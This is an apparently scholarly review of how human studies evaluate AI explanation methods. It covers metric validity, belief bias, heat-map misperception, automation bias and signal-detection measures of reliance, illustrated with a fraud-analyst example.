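A tester can check a counterfactual explanation by giving the altered case to the model and seeing whether the output changes. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) used only counterfactuals that passed this check and examined whether seven other metrics predicted people's ratings. The 85 explanations came from models that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, estimated obesity levels and diagnosed heart disease. The 167 participants rated explanations on qualities such as clarity, plausibility and detail, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a single score.

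Across all 85 explanations, only one metric had a significant correlation with that score. This was the trust score, with an r of 0.307, enough to account for about 9% of the variation. Despite its name, it involves no human trust:

Trust score = (distance to the nearest cases of any other class) / (distance to the nearest cases of the predicted class)

If the model now approves an altered order that lies 2 units from the nearest approved orders and 3 units from the nearest declined ones, the order's trust score is 1.5. The other six metrics, including the number of features changed and the size of the change, had correlations between -0.1 and 0.1.

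The correlations differed by dataset. For mushrooms, several metrics correlated negatively with ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, the significant correlations were mostly positive, from 0.37 to 0.52, and for heart disease there were none. One metric, which measures how unrelated the changed features are, correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people wanted small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. But on the rating scale they describe, 1 is the most favourable answer and 4 the least, and they don't mention reversing it. If they kept those numbers, the preferences are reversed, and a high trust score goes with worse ratings. Either way, the change of sign between datasets is a problem for the metrics.

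Combining metrics did not help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics in five types of statistical model. Four types did worse on average than always predicting the mean rating, and the fifth often failed to produce a fit. In the example they present in most detail, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination explained 33% of the variation. Much of that fit could be luck, because it was the best of 127 attempts on 25 explanations.

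The study found no metric that could replace human ratings, though it was large enough to detect one. It could not rule out a modest relationship, because with 25 or 30 explanations per dataset it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if that correlation was 0.50 or more. The ratings also varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on a four-point scale, perhaps because the same method had generated every explanation. Earlier experiments also showed that ratings are a poor guide to what people can do with an explanation.

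### Two scores with high correlations

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, report a correlation of 0.97 between their metric and human trust. They studied concept bottleneck models, in which the explanation is part of the model. The model first decides which named concepts apply to a photo of a bird, such as "red bill", then uses only those to choose a species. Clarity combines three proportions:

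Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

S, or sparsity, is the share of available concepts that the model leaves out. P, or precision, is the share of the chosen concepts that match human annotations of the photo. A, or accuracy, is the share of photos the model classifies correctly. Their best model had S = 0.966, P = 0.538 and A = 0.775, which gives a Clarity of 0.72. An ordinary average would give 0.76, but the Clarity formula pulls the result towards the lowest of the three values.

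Fifty people each looked at 30 photos, together with the concepts a model had chosen. They rated whether the model had classified each photo correctly, from −2 (almost sure it was wrong) to 2 (almost sure it was right). Panousis and Marcos call a model's average rating its trust score, which is unrelated to the metric of the same name for counterfactuals.

The 0.97 correlation comes from eight data points, one for each model. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.86 to almost 1, so it is very unlikely to be chance. But the models fall into two groups. One group learned its concepts from human annotations and averaged 0.56 for Clarity and 0.79 for trust. The other relied on a general-purpose model that matches images to text, and averaged 0.25 for Clarity and −0.03 for trust. If each group contained four models and trust depended only on the group, the correlation would still be around 0.95.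 The study therefore shows that people trusted one type of model more and that the same type scored higher on Clarity, but it gives little evidence that Clarity can rank models of the same type.

Precision alone reached 0.94, and eight models are too few to show that the full formula is any better. Precision is also close to what participants could check. If the list includes "red bill" and the bird's bill is black, the model will get both a lower precision score and a lower rating from the participant. In the terms used earlier, both reflect plausibility more than correctness. The ratings also did not measure whether people could tell right classifications from wrong ones. Model accuracy had a correlation of −0.47 with trust, which is too uncertain to mean much but gives no sign that people trusted the more accurate models more.

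The evidence for the other score is much better. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) tried to predict how well people understand single units inside image classifiers. A unit is a small component of the network, and researchers often explain it by showing images that activate it strongly or weakly.

The human data came mainly from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Participants studied example images for a unit, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. About 30 people judged each unit, and the share of correct answers was its human score. The automated score does the same task. It uses a model of how similar two images look to people, and matches the new images to the examples:

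Probability of a correct choice = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

For the image that activates the unit more, Δ₊ is the average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Δ₋ is the same quantity for the other image. The function σ turns the difference between Δ₊ and Δ₋ into a probability, and α is a constant that the researchers set using 5% of the units with human data. A unit's score is the average over 20 such choices.

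Across individual units, the automated and human scores had a correlation of 0.80. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.82, because of the noise from having only 30 answers per unit. When they averaged the units in each network, the correlation was 0.98.

Zimmermann and colleagues then used the score to predict how people would do on units that nobody had tested. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in two networks and recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, and the correlation between score and performance was 0.85. Testing only the extremes raises the correlation, but the score still correctly predicted which units would be easy and which would be hard. They later scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, and estimate that doing this with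 human participants would have cost over a billion dollars.

Four things probably helped this score predict human results where others failed. It imitates one specific human task, its similarity measure was trained on human judgements, the human scores were fairly reliable, and the units ranged from nearly incomprehensible to nearly obvious. Standard correctness metrics lack the first two advantages because they were designed to compare an explanation with a model.

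For the same reason, this score can't replace a correctness test. The example images did activate the unit strongly or weakly, so the score only has to predict whether people will see what the images have in common. A retailer could try to build a similar predictor for fraud charts from a large set of its analysts' answers. The retailer might then learn cheaply which charts analysts would find easy to use, but an incorrect chart could get a high score, so the retailer would still have to test each chart against the model.

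## Prior beliefs as a source of bias, and how to control for them

People's performance on a test of an explanation depends partly on what they believed before they saw it. An analyst who already thinks that mismatched addresses indicate fraud may predict a model's score correctly without learning anything from the explanation.

This is an effect of belief bias, which psychologists have long studied with pairs of arguments like these:

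- All birds are animals. No animals can fly. Therefore no birds can fly.
- All cats are animals. No animals can fly. Therefore no cats can fly.

Both arguments are logically valid, since each conclusion follows from its premises, even though one premise is false. But people reject the argument about birds more often because they know birds can fly. Time pressure strengthens this tendency, which matters here because crowd workers usually earn more per hour if they hurry.

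### How belief bias inflates forward simulation

In forward simulation, participants can often score well by simply giving the answer they think is true. Suppose analysts have to predict whether a model will call each order fraudulent. They know nothing about the model, so they answer with their own judgement. If the model is right with probability m, the analysts are right with probability h, and their errors are unrelated, the share of correct predictions will be:

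Match = mh + (1 − m)(1 − h)

If a model is right 90% of the time and analysts are right 80% of the time, their answers match 74% of the time: both are right in 72% of cases and both are wrong in 2%. The match would be higher if the analysts and the model tended to make mistakes on the same orders.

This affects comparisons between explanations as well as the overall scores. If a chart makes analysts better at spotting fraud, raising h from 80% to 90%, the match rises to 82%, even if they have learned nothing about the model. If the model is right on half of the test cases, the match stays at 50% whatever h is.

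*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) found that people tend to predict that a classifier will choose the label they themselves believe is correct. Participants predicted which of two labels an image classifier would choose for a set of photos, which it got wrong twice as often as right. Without explanations, they correctly predicted 85% of its right answers but only 33% of its mistakes. The gap was wider for familiar categories, where people were surer of the truth.

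Combining example images with heat maps raised participants' accuracy on the classifier's mistakes to 44% and lowered their accuracy on its right answers to 79%. Overall accuracy rose from 50% to 55%. But if those rates held for a classifier that was right 90% of the time, overall accuracy would fall from 80% to 75%. The same explanations would seem to help in one study and hurt in another only because the researchers had chosen a different share of mistakes.

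### A good model and a poor one

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested whether belief bias could change which explanation method performs best. They recruited 123 crowd workers, who gave about 4,300 answers. Each worker read questions and short Wikipedia passages, marked the words they expected a model to give as its answer, and then saw the model's actual answer.

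The good model had learned to answer such questions and got about 75% right. The researchers trained the poor model to pick the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word, so it was right only about 15% of the time. If asked when the Latin version of "Norman" was first recorded, it would answer "recorded". The researchers also gave each model adversarial passages, which contain an added sentence that tends to fool models but not people.

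Some workers saw no explanation. Others saw the ten words with the highest scores for the start and end of the model's answer, according to either plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. Each worker took part in only one condition.

| Model and passages | No explanation: gave the true answer | No explanation: predicted the model | Integrated Gradients: predicted the model | Plain gradients: predicted the model |
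|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ordinary | .46 | .45 | .84 | .79 |
| Good, adversarial | .48 | .38 | .52 | .49 |
| Poor, ordinary | .48 | .16 | .58 | .69 |
| Poor, adversarial | .34 | .12 | .63 | .72 |

On ordinary passages, Integrated Gradients did best for the good model, but plain gradients did best for the poor one. A researcher who tested only the good model, as most do, would have picked the method that did worse when people couldn't rely on common sense. Workers who saw no explanation of the poor model kept giving the true answer to the question about half the time, even though they saw after every question that the model had answered something else.

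The reversal appears only when early answers are excluded, which weakens the evidence for it. González and colleagues discarded the first 15 of each worker's 35 answers as training, after noticing that accuracy rose at about that point. With all the answers included, plain gradients led on both models, by .82 to .71 on the good one and .64 to .34 on the poor one. The researchers report a significant difference between the methods only for the poor model. In both analyses, plain gradients had a larger advantage on the poor model, and Integrated Gradients took people longer to learn from.

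Belief bias alone can't explain the high scores on the good model either, because the no-explanation group had the same beliefs and predicted only 45% of the model's answers. Workers who saw Integrated Gradients highlights gave the true answer 88% of the time, compared with 46% for those who saw no explanation. The highlighted words may have helped them find the answer in the passage. This is also a case of leakage, because the highlights stayed visible during the test. The researchers kept them visible because they thought people could not learn enough from a few examples to manage without them.

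### Four controls and what they cost

One way to control for prior beliefs is to set the task in an invented domain, about which participants have none. Earlier studies, for example, asked people to recommend medicines to aliens, and the simulated curves in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* served the same purpose. The drawback is that participants also lack the knowledge real users would bring to the task.

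*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) used an easier version. Its 242 participants saw an AI's prediction and an explanation while judging whether people earned more than $50,000 from their age and education. Some participants saw these features labelled only as "feature A" and "feature B". They agreed with the AI 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real labels. Removing prior beliefs may therefore reduce belief bias but increase automation bias, by making people more willing to follow a machine.

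Another control is to use a model that departs from common sense, like the poor model above. The true answer is then nearly useless as a prediction of the model's output, but nobody would deploy such a model, and its simple rule may be easier to explain than a good model's occasional mistakes. A mediocre model may be a better choice. In a second experiment by González and colleagues, 48 people saw explanations from two models and chose the one they thought would perform better. They picked the good model over the poor one 89% of the time with plain gradients and 95% with Integrated Gradients, which was not a significant difference. When the alternative was a mediocre model, they picked the good one 85% of the time with plain gradients and 52% with Integrated Gradients.

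Researchers can also keep a realistic model and choose more items on which its output differs from the truth. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) balanced their items so that the model was right on half of them. They asked undergraduates to predict the model's output on film reviews and income records, before and after seeing explanations. When they combined the results of forward simulation with those of questions about altered inputs, LIME was the only one of five explanation methods that clearly improved predictions, and it did so only on the income records. The gain was 11 points, with a margin of error of about 9.

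Participants still correctly predicted about 70% of the model's outputs in forward simulation before they saw any explanations. They may have learned from the 16 labelled examples, or they may have tended to get the same cases wrong as the model, which balancing doesn't prevent. Balancing also makes a model look much worse than it is, since the models in this study were right more than 80% of the time in normal use. Participants who know that half the outputs are wrong may study an explanation more suspiciously than they would at work. Researchers can estimate performance in normal use by weighting the results for right and wrong outputs by how often each occurs, but this doesn't correct for the extra suspicion.

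The last control is to ask for each participant's own answer before showing them any model output. This records beliefs without removing them, but stating an answer can change what people do next. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Those who gave a provisional diagnosis first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They also rated its advice as less useful.

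One way to reduce this effect is to collect all the first answers in an earlier session and repeat the items later in a different order. Another is to collect them from a separate group, which avoids influencing the main participants but shows only the typical belief about each item. Researchers can also recruit people whose beliefs don't determine their answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* used participants who knew some science but not enough to solve the exam problems. Anyone who claimed to know an answer immediately was asked to give it before seeing the AI's.

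### Separating agreement from disagreement

Once researchers have people's first answers, they can estimate an explanation's effect separately for items where those answers agree with the model and items where they don't. A suitable regression for forward simulation is:

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁Dᵢⱼ + β₂Eᵢⱼ + β₃(Dᵢⱼ × Eᵢⱼ) + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is 1 if participant i correctly predicts the model's output on item j, and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the participant's first answer differed from that output, and E is 1 if they saw an explanation. The terms uᵢ and vⱼ allow for differences between participants and between items, which makes this a mixed-effects model, and εᵢⱼ is the remaining error. The explanation's effect is β₂ where the participant and the model agreed, and β₂ + β₃ where they disagreed. (A logistic version suits yes/no outcomes better, but its coefficients are harder to read.)

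Suppose analysts in a study make 200 predictions without a chart and 200 with one, and their first answers agreed with the model on 80% of the orders.

| Analyst's first answer | Correct without the chart | Correct with the chart | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 152 of 160 (95%) | 144 of 160 (90%) | −5 points |
| Disagreed with the model | 10 of 40 (25%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | +30 points |
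| All orders | 162 of 200 (81%) | 166 of 200 (83%) | +2 points |

If we ignore the participant and item terms, β₀ is 0.95, β₁ is −0.70, β₂ is −0.05 and β₃ is 0.35. The overall gain was only 2 points, but the gain was 30 points on the orders where analysts could not succeed by trusting their own judgement. If analysts had disagreed with the model on half the orders, the same chart would have given an overall gain of 12.5 points.

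If people always predicted that the model would answer as they did, β₀ would be 1 and β₁ would be −1, so a β₁ coefficient of −0.70 means that analysts without a chart relied heavily on their own views.

The estimate for disagreements is imprecise because there are few of them. Even if all the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the 30-point gain would run from about 10 to 50 points, so a study should include extra items on which people and the model are likely to disagree. Researchers also have to record people's first answers before showing any explanations, since an explanation might change what people believe about the item. They should assign explanations at random. Random assignment makes each of the two effects a fair comparison, but the effects could still differ because the disputed items are harder.

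Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, fitted a similar regression to participants' predictions about an image classifier, but split the items by whether the classifier was right. Heat maps raised the share of correct predictions by 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong and lowered it by about 3 points when the classifier was right. Splitting by correctness is a good substitute for splitting by agreement when people nearly always know the truth, as with everyday photos, but a poor one for fraud, where the analyst may be wrong.

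The same split is useful in studies of decisions. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measured how often people kept their own correct answer when an AI gave a wrong one. The strength of a belief matters as well as its content. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% of the time when they were most confident.

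### How people use their beliefs in a decision

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how people weigh their own beliefs against an AI's advice. Half of the 26 participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000, and half guessed people's professions from short biographies. They judged 16 cases without the AI, then the same 16 in random order with the AI's prediction and an explanation, while thinking aloud. Many did not notice that the cases were repeats. The AI was right on 10 of the 16.

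Participants saw a LIME chart or highlighted words as the explanation for half the cases. For the rest, they saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with its predictions and the true answers. People working alone were right about 61% of the time on income and 60% on professions. With LIME, they were right 61% and 64% of the time. With similar cases, they reached 71% on both tasks, better than the AI's 62.5%.

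Combining the counts from the two tasks gives the following picture:

| AI's prediction | Participant's first answer | Final answer correct with LIME | Final answer correct with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 13 of 31 (42%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 of 47 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Right | Right | 89 of 95 (94%) | 88 of 88 (100%) |
| Right | Wrong | 25 of 35 (71%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |

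With LIME explanations, people who had first answered correctly on their own switched to a wrong answer in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong. In their comments, which may explain this, some said they had only a weak sense of the answer and deferred to the AI, and one complained that the highlighted words made them "think less".

When people did override the AI, they generally had one of three reasons. Some felt strongly that the answer was different. For example, one participant knew that truck drivers can earn well and dismissed a low prediction. Others thought the explanation gave the wrong weight to a feature, or saw a sign that the AI was unreliable, most often that it had been wrong about both similar cases.

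The comparison between explanations is not quite fair, because the similar cases came with true answers and so gave participants facts about income and professions as well as about the AI. Nobody saw the AI's predictions without an explanation, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the predictions. It also had few participants, most of them experienced with machine learning. Their comments are still useful evidence that people check explanations against what they already believe, and that a chart can weaken a correct belief.

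### Whether to remove beliefs or keep them

Researchers disagree about whether a good study should remove the influence of participants' beliefs. Those in favour argue that the study should measure only the explanation. If one retailer's analysts distrust new cards and another's distrust odd addresses, the same chart may do well with one team and badly with the other, and neither result would be much evidence of the chart's quality. Leaving beliefs in also favours explanations that agree with them, and Herman feared that persuasive methods would spread this way.

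The main argument for keeping prior beliefs comes from Chen, Feng and colleagues, who prove that explanations can't work without them in some tasks. Most explanations are computed from the model alone, so they can teach people what the model does. But once people have seen the model's output, such an explanation adds no information about whether that output is true. To spot a mistake, people have to compare the explanation with something they know about the task. In the paper's example, an alien who knows no human language sees the word "basketball" highlighted in an article that a model has labelled as sport. The alien can learn that the model links the word with the label, but can't tell whether the link makes sense.

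The proof assumes that the model's output already makes the best possible use of what the model has learned. In practice, an analyst may see from a chart with equally long red and green bars that the prediction was uncertain, which a bare "fraud" label would not show. A few participants in the think-aloud study noticed such signals. So explanations may help a little even where people have no relevant beliefs, but most of the ways people catch mistakes seem to depend on knowing something about the task.

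This supports letting participants use their prior beliefs in a test of decisions. If an experiment hid the feature names from fraud analysts, they could not notice that the model had given too much weight to a harmless feature, and helping them notice such errors is a large part of the chart's purpose.

For forward simulation, the proof leaves room for removing them, since people can learn what a model does without knowing anything about the task. However, beliefs also affect how people read an explanation. Yang, Folke and Shafto propose that people compare a heat map with the one they would have drawn themselves:

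Weight of a label = prior belief × exp(−λ(1 − s))

The prior belief is how likely the person thought the AI was to choose that label before seeing the map. The similarity s, between 0 and 1, is how closely the map resembles what people would highlight for the label, and λ sets how much the resemblance matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI will label a photo "toaster" and a 30% chance that it will label it "quill". The heat map has a similarity of 0.2 to what they would highlight for a toaster and 0.8 for a quill. With λ at 3, the weights are 0.064 for "toaster" and 0.165 for "quill", so the person now thinks "quill" is 72% likely. Across 89 photos, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's actual answers, and it did better than prior beliefs alone.

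If people read explanations in this way, results from an invented domain may not carry over to one where they have strong expectations. An invented domain can still show that people can learn about a model from a given type of chart, which is worth knowing before paying for analysts' time. For a claim about fraud analysts, it is better to test them with their existing beliefs, record those beliefs, and include enough orders on which the analysts disagree with the model.

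A pilot without explanations would help researchers choose those orders. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends such pilots because an explanation can only improve decisions by adding to what people can already do without it. Its reanalysis of two earlier experiments found that explanations could add a good deal when people were trying to detect deceptive text, but almost nothing when they were judging whether a text was positive or negative. If analysts in a pilot already recognised nearly everything a chart would show them, the retailer could change the chart before the full study.

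## Display effects, rating habits and readiness to agree

Participants' answers also depend on how an explanation looks, how each person uses a rating scale and how readily they accept a machine's advice. Researchers usually have to ask participants what they believe, but these other influences tend to show up in the answers, so a statistical model can estimate them if the study varies the right factors.

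### How people misread a heat map over text

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people take the colours in a heat map at face value. They showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from online reviews and described a model that judged whether each review was positive or negative. Every word had a red background, and a deeper red meant more influence on the model. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7, giving 7,500 ratings.

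Each participant saw a different random set of colours, so long words were no redder on average than short ones. Any tendency to rate long words higher therefore had to come from the reader.

Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should have. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight characters, and then fell. The rise may be due to the larger patch of red behind longer words. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Ratings also drifted upwards during the session and were still rising at the end, perhaps because people held back their highest scores at first in case something redder appeared later.

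Some effects seem to have come from participants' own ideas about what should matter. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than mild ones of the same colour, which is a form of belief bias. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7, unsure why a full stop would be important.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model. They then ran it with 60 new English speakers, using colours that Integrated Gradients had produced for a real model. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) later used Wikipedia sentences. The table shows which effects were statistically significant with an ordinary heat map.

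| Influence on ratings | English reviews, random colours | German sentences, random colours | English reviews, Integrated Gradients | Wikipedia, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order in the session | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Colour compared with the rest of the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes |
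| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Word length was the only factor that mattered every time, though its pattern varied. In German, which has longer words, ratings levelled off at about 15 characters. The Integrated Gradients column is based on 3,000 ratings, fewer than half as many as in the first study, so small effects could have gone undetected.

Jacovi and colleagues mainly tested whether the colour of one word affects how people read the word beside it. If a heat map scores "New" and "York" separately, a reader may not judge them separately. Using random colours and 64 participants, they found two opposite effects. When the word on the left belonged to the same phrase, it pulled the rating towards its own colour, at least for words of medium redness. An unrelated neighbour on either side pushed the rating away from its own colour, so a word next to a deep red one seemed less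 important than it would have alone.

The pattern changed when 36 other people saw colours based on SHAP values. This time, the word on the right within the same phrase pulled or pushed the rating, depending on how red the rated word was. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because the SHAP values of neighbouring words depend on each other, and they question whether heat maps should score single words at all. It is an open question whether the same thing happens with adjacent bars in a fraud chart, such as those for the billing and shipping addresses.

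### Separating the display from the person

To estimate these effects, Schuff and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model in which each influence adds to or subtracts from a hidden score:

Perceived importance = f(colour) + g(word length) + h(sentence length) + k(order) + … + participant + error

The researchers fit f, g, h and k to the data as curves, so an effect can rise and then fall, as the effect of word length did. The full model also includes interactions between pairs of influences. The participant term is positive for someone who rates everything high and negative for someone who rates everything low. Another term accounts for some people responding to colour more strongly than others.

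The researchers also use the data to estimate cut-off points, which turn the score into a rating. In the first English study, a score between 3.29 and 5.15 corresponded to a 4, and one between 5.15 and 7.10 to a 5. If a short word scores 5.0 and an equally red longer word scores 5.5, the most likely rating is 4 for the short word and 5 for the longer one. With cut-off points, researchers don't have to assume that the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 4 to 5.

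The participant term matters most when people don't all rate the same things. Suppose one fraud analyst rates every chart between 5 and 7 and another rates every chart between 2 and 4. If the first saw mostly SHAP charts and the second mostly LIME charts, the raw averages would favour SHAP even if each analyst liked both equally. A mixed-effects model relies largely on comparing each analyst's SHAP ratings with their own LIME ratings, which it can't do if a different small group of analysts rated each method.

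The model also can't correct for a habit that all participants share unless the study was designed to reveal it. If ratings drift upwards during a session and every participant sees LIME last, a regression can't separate the drift from a preference for LIME, so researchers have to vary the order between participants. If people are satisfied with any text that looks like a reason, as they were with placebic explanations, only a control condition with such a text will reveal it.

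### Correcting the colours

Schuff and colleagues then used their fitted model to choose colours that people would read more evenly. No single rating is the right one for a given shade of red, so they needed a standard. They used the score that the model predicts for the same colour in a fixed reference setting, meaning one particular combination of word length, sentence length and the other properties. The procedure takes each word in turn:

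1. Predict the word's perceived importance, p, from its current colour and its actual setting. This is an average over the 50 participants and 150 sentences of the first study.
2. Predict r, the perceived importance of the word's original colour in the reference setting.
3. Subtract to get the bias, b = p − r. If b is positive, people are likely to overrate the word, and if it is negative, they are likely to underrate it.
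4. Make the colour a little lighter if b is positive, or a little deeper if b is negative.
5. Go on to the next word, then repeat the whole sentence with a smaller adjustment.

The repetition is necessary because lightening one word changes how the others look by comparison. On pass t of n, the adjustment is:

New colour = old colour − α(1 − (t − 1)/n)² × (sign of b)

Suppose colours run from 0 to 1, α is 0.05 and there are 100 passes. A word with a colour of 0.60, a p of 5.4 and an r of 5.0 has a bias of 0.4, so the first pass lowers its colour to 0.55. By pass 51, each adjustment has shrunk to 0.0125.

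The procedure removed all of the predicted bias for the review "Horrible service" and 84% of it for "I remain unhappy". The model that produced the new colours also predicted the bias, so these figures don't show whether the colours reduce bias in people. The Integrated Gradients study tested this with 60 participants, who each saw 50 sentences with the original colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with a bar for each word.

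The bars removed the effect of word length, presumably because the bar for a long word takes up no more room than the bar for a short one. The corrected colours replaced the original length effect with a different one that was equally distorting. They also raised ratings overall by a little less than a point.

With corrected colours, ratings no longer drifted during the session, and Schuff and colleagues count this as a success. However, the drift wasn't statistically significant with the original colours in this study either, so there may have been little to remove. Neither alternative dealt with most of the other effects. People who saw bars still judged each word against the rest of the sentence, although Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars' fixed top and bottom to prevent this.

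The choice of reference setting may have weakened the correction. Schuff and colleagues drew 10,001 random combinations of properties and used the one with the median predicted score, which was a strongly negative word of about 25 characters in a sentence of about four words. They had dropped words of 20 characters or more before fitting the model, so they were judging every colour against a prediction for a word longer than any in the model's data.

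Correction also complicates functional testing, because the colours on the screen no longer match the method's scores. A tester would need to compute correctness before and after the change to see how much it falls. Changing the format is simpler, because a retailer that already uses bars avoids the word-length effect without adjusting any scores, though it still has to vary the order of charts in its study.

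### How far people defer to a machine

An analyst who reads a chart as intended may still show automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on this bias by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

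Those figures are probably higher than they would be in a hospital, because the first ten suggestions were always right, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives a more moderate estimate, that faulty clinical decision support makes an incorrect judgement 26% more likely.

Experience made more difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes raised false alarms. On the false-alarm scans, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers chose it 63% of the time in both conditions.

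Crowd workers may show more automation bias than professionals doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four had used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine had used crowd workers with no stake in the outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. A retailer therefore can't assume that its analysts will behave like crowd workers, or that their experience will prevent automation bias.

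Adding an explanation to AI advice can make people more likely to accept the advice when it is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated text with help from an AI model. When they saw the model's judgement with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided raters on the items the model had got wrong. The drop was not statistically significant when they saw only the judgement.

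### Telling good advice from bad

If analysts accept more of a model's recommendations when they see a chart, they may have become better at recognising good recommendations or just readier to agree. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Signal detection theory measures this ability separately from readiness to agree.

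Let H be the share of correct advice that people accept, and F the share of wrong advice that they accept. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(.50) is 0, z(.80) is 0.84 and z(.20) is −0.84. If d′ is 0, people accept wrong advice as often as correct advice, and a higher d′ means they are better at telling the two apart. A negative c means they lean towards accepting advice, whether correct or wrong, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting it.

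Here is an invented result for a fraud chart:

| | Without the chart | With the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (H) | .80 | .90 |
| Wrong advice accepted (F) | .45 | .60 |
| d′ | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| c | −0.36 | −0.77 |

The chart barely changed the analysts' ability to tell good advice from bad, but it made them much readier to agree. Whether their decisions improve depends on how often the model is right. With two possible decisions and advice that is right with probability m, the share of correct decisions is mH + (1 − m)(1 − F). If the model is right 90% of the time, the chart raises this share from 77.5% to 85%. At 60% it makes no difference, and at 50% it lowers the share from 67.5% to 65%. A researcher who tested only an accurate model could therefore report that the chart improves decisions, but if a retailer's model later fell below 60% accuracy, the chart would make decisions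 worse.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a richer display of AI advice raised acceptance of correct advice from 67.8% to 77.4% and acceptance of wrong advice from 56.2% to 64.6%, compared with a simpler display. Calculated from these rates, d′, which measures how well people distinguish correct advice from wrong advice, rises from 0.31 to 0.38, while c falls from −0.31 to −0.56, indicating a greater readiness to accept any advice. Because the AI was right on 75% of trials, the richer display still led to more correct decisions overall.

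Researchers can estimate these quantities with a mixed-effects model:

Probability of accepting = Φ(β₀ + β₁R + β₂E + β₃(R × E) + participant + order)

R is 1 if the advice was right, E is 1 if the analyst saw the chart, and Φ is the inverse of z, so it converts a position on the bell curve back into a share. β₁ is d′ without the chart, and β₃ is the chart's effect on d′. β₂ measures how much the chart increased acceptance of wrong advice. Without the last two terms, the invented result gives β₁ = 0.97, β₂ = 0.38 and β₃ = 0.06.

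Fitting one model to everyone's answers also avoids a problem with computing d′ separately for each person. Someone who accepts all ten correct recommendations has an H of 1, for which z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) handles such cases by adding half an acceptance and one extra trial, which here would make H 10.5/11, or .95. With only ten trials, that adjustment changes d′ substantially.

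Estimates of d′ are imprecise even in fairly large studies. If the invented rates came from 100 correct and 100 wrong recommendations in each condition, with independent answers, the 95% interval for the change in d′ would run from about −0.5 to 0.6. The interval for the change in c would be about half as wide, from about −0.7 to −0.1. A study of that size could easily detect that people had become more ready to agree but miss a worthwhile improvement in their judgement.

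This caution applies to Benk and Miller (2026), who used signal detection to describe the decision itself in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. In fraud terms, their H would be the share of frauds an analyst declines, and F the share of good orders the analyst declines. Their 290 participants judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with the help of a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Compared with no AI, a recommendation alone lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly.

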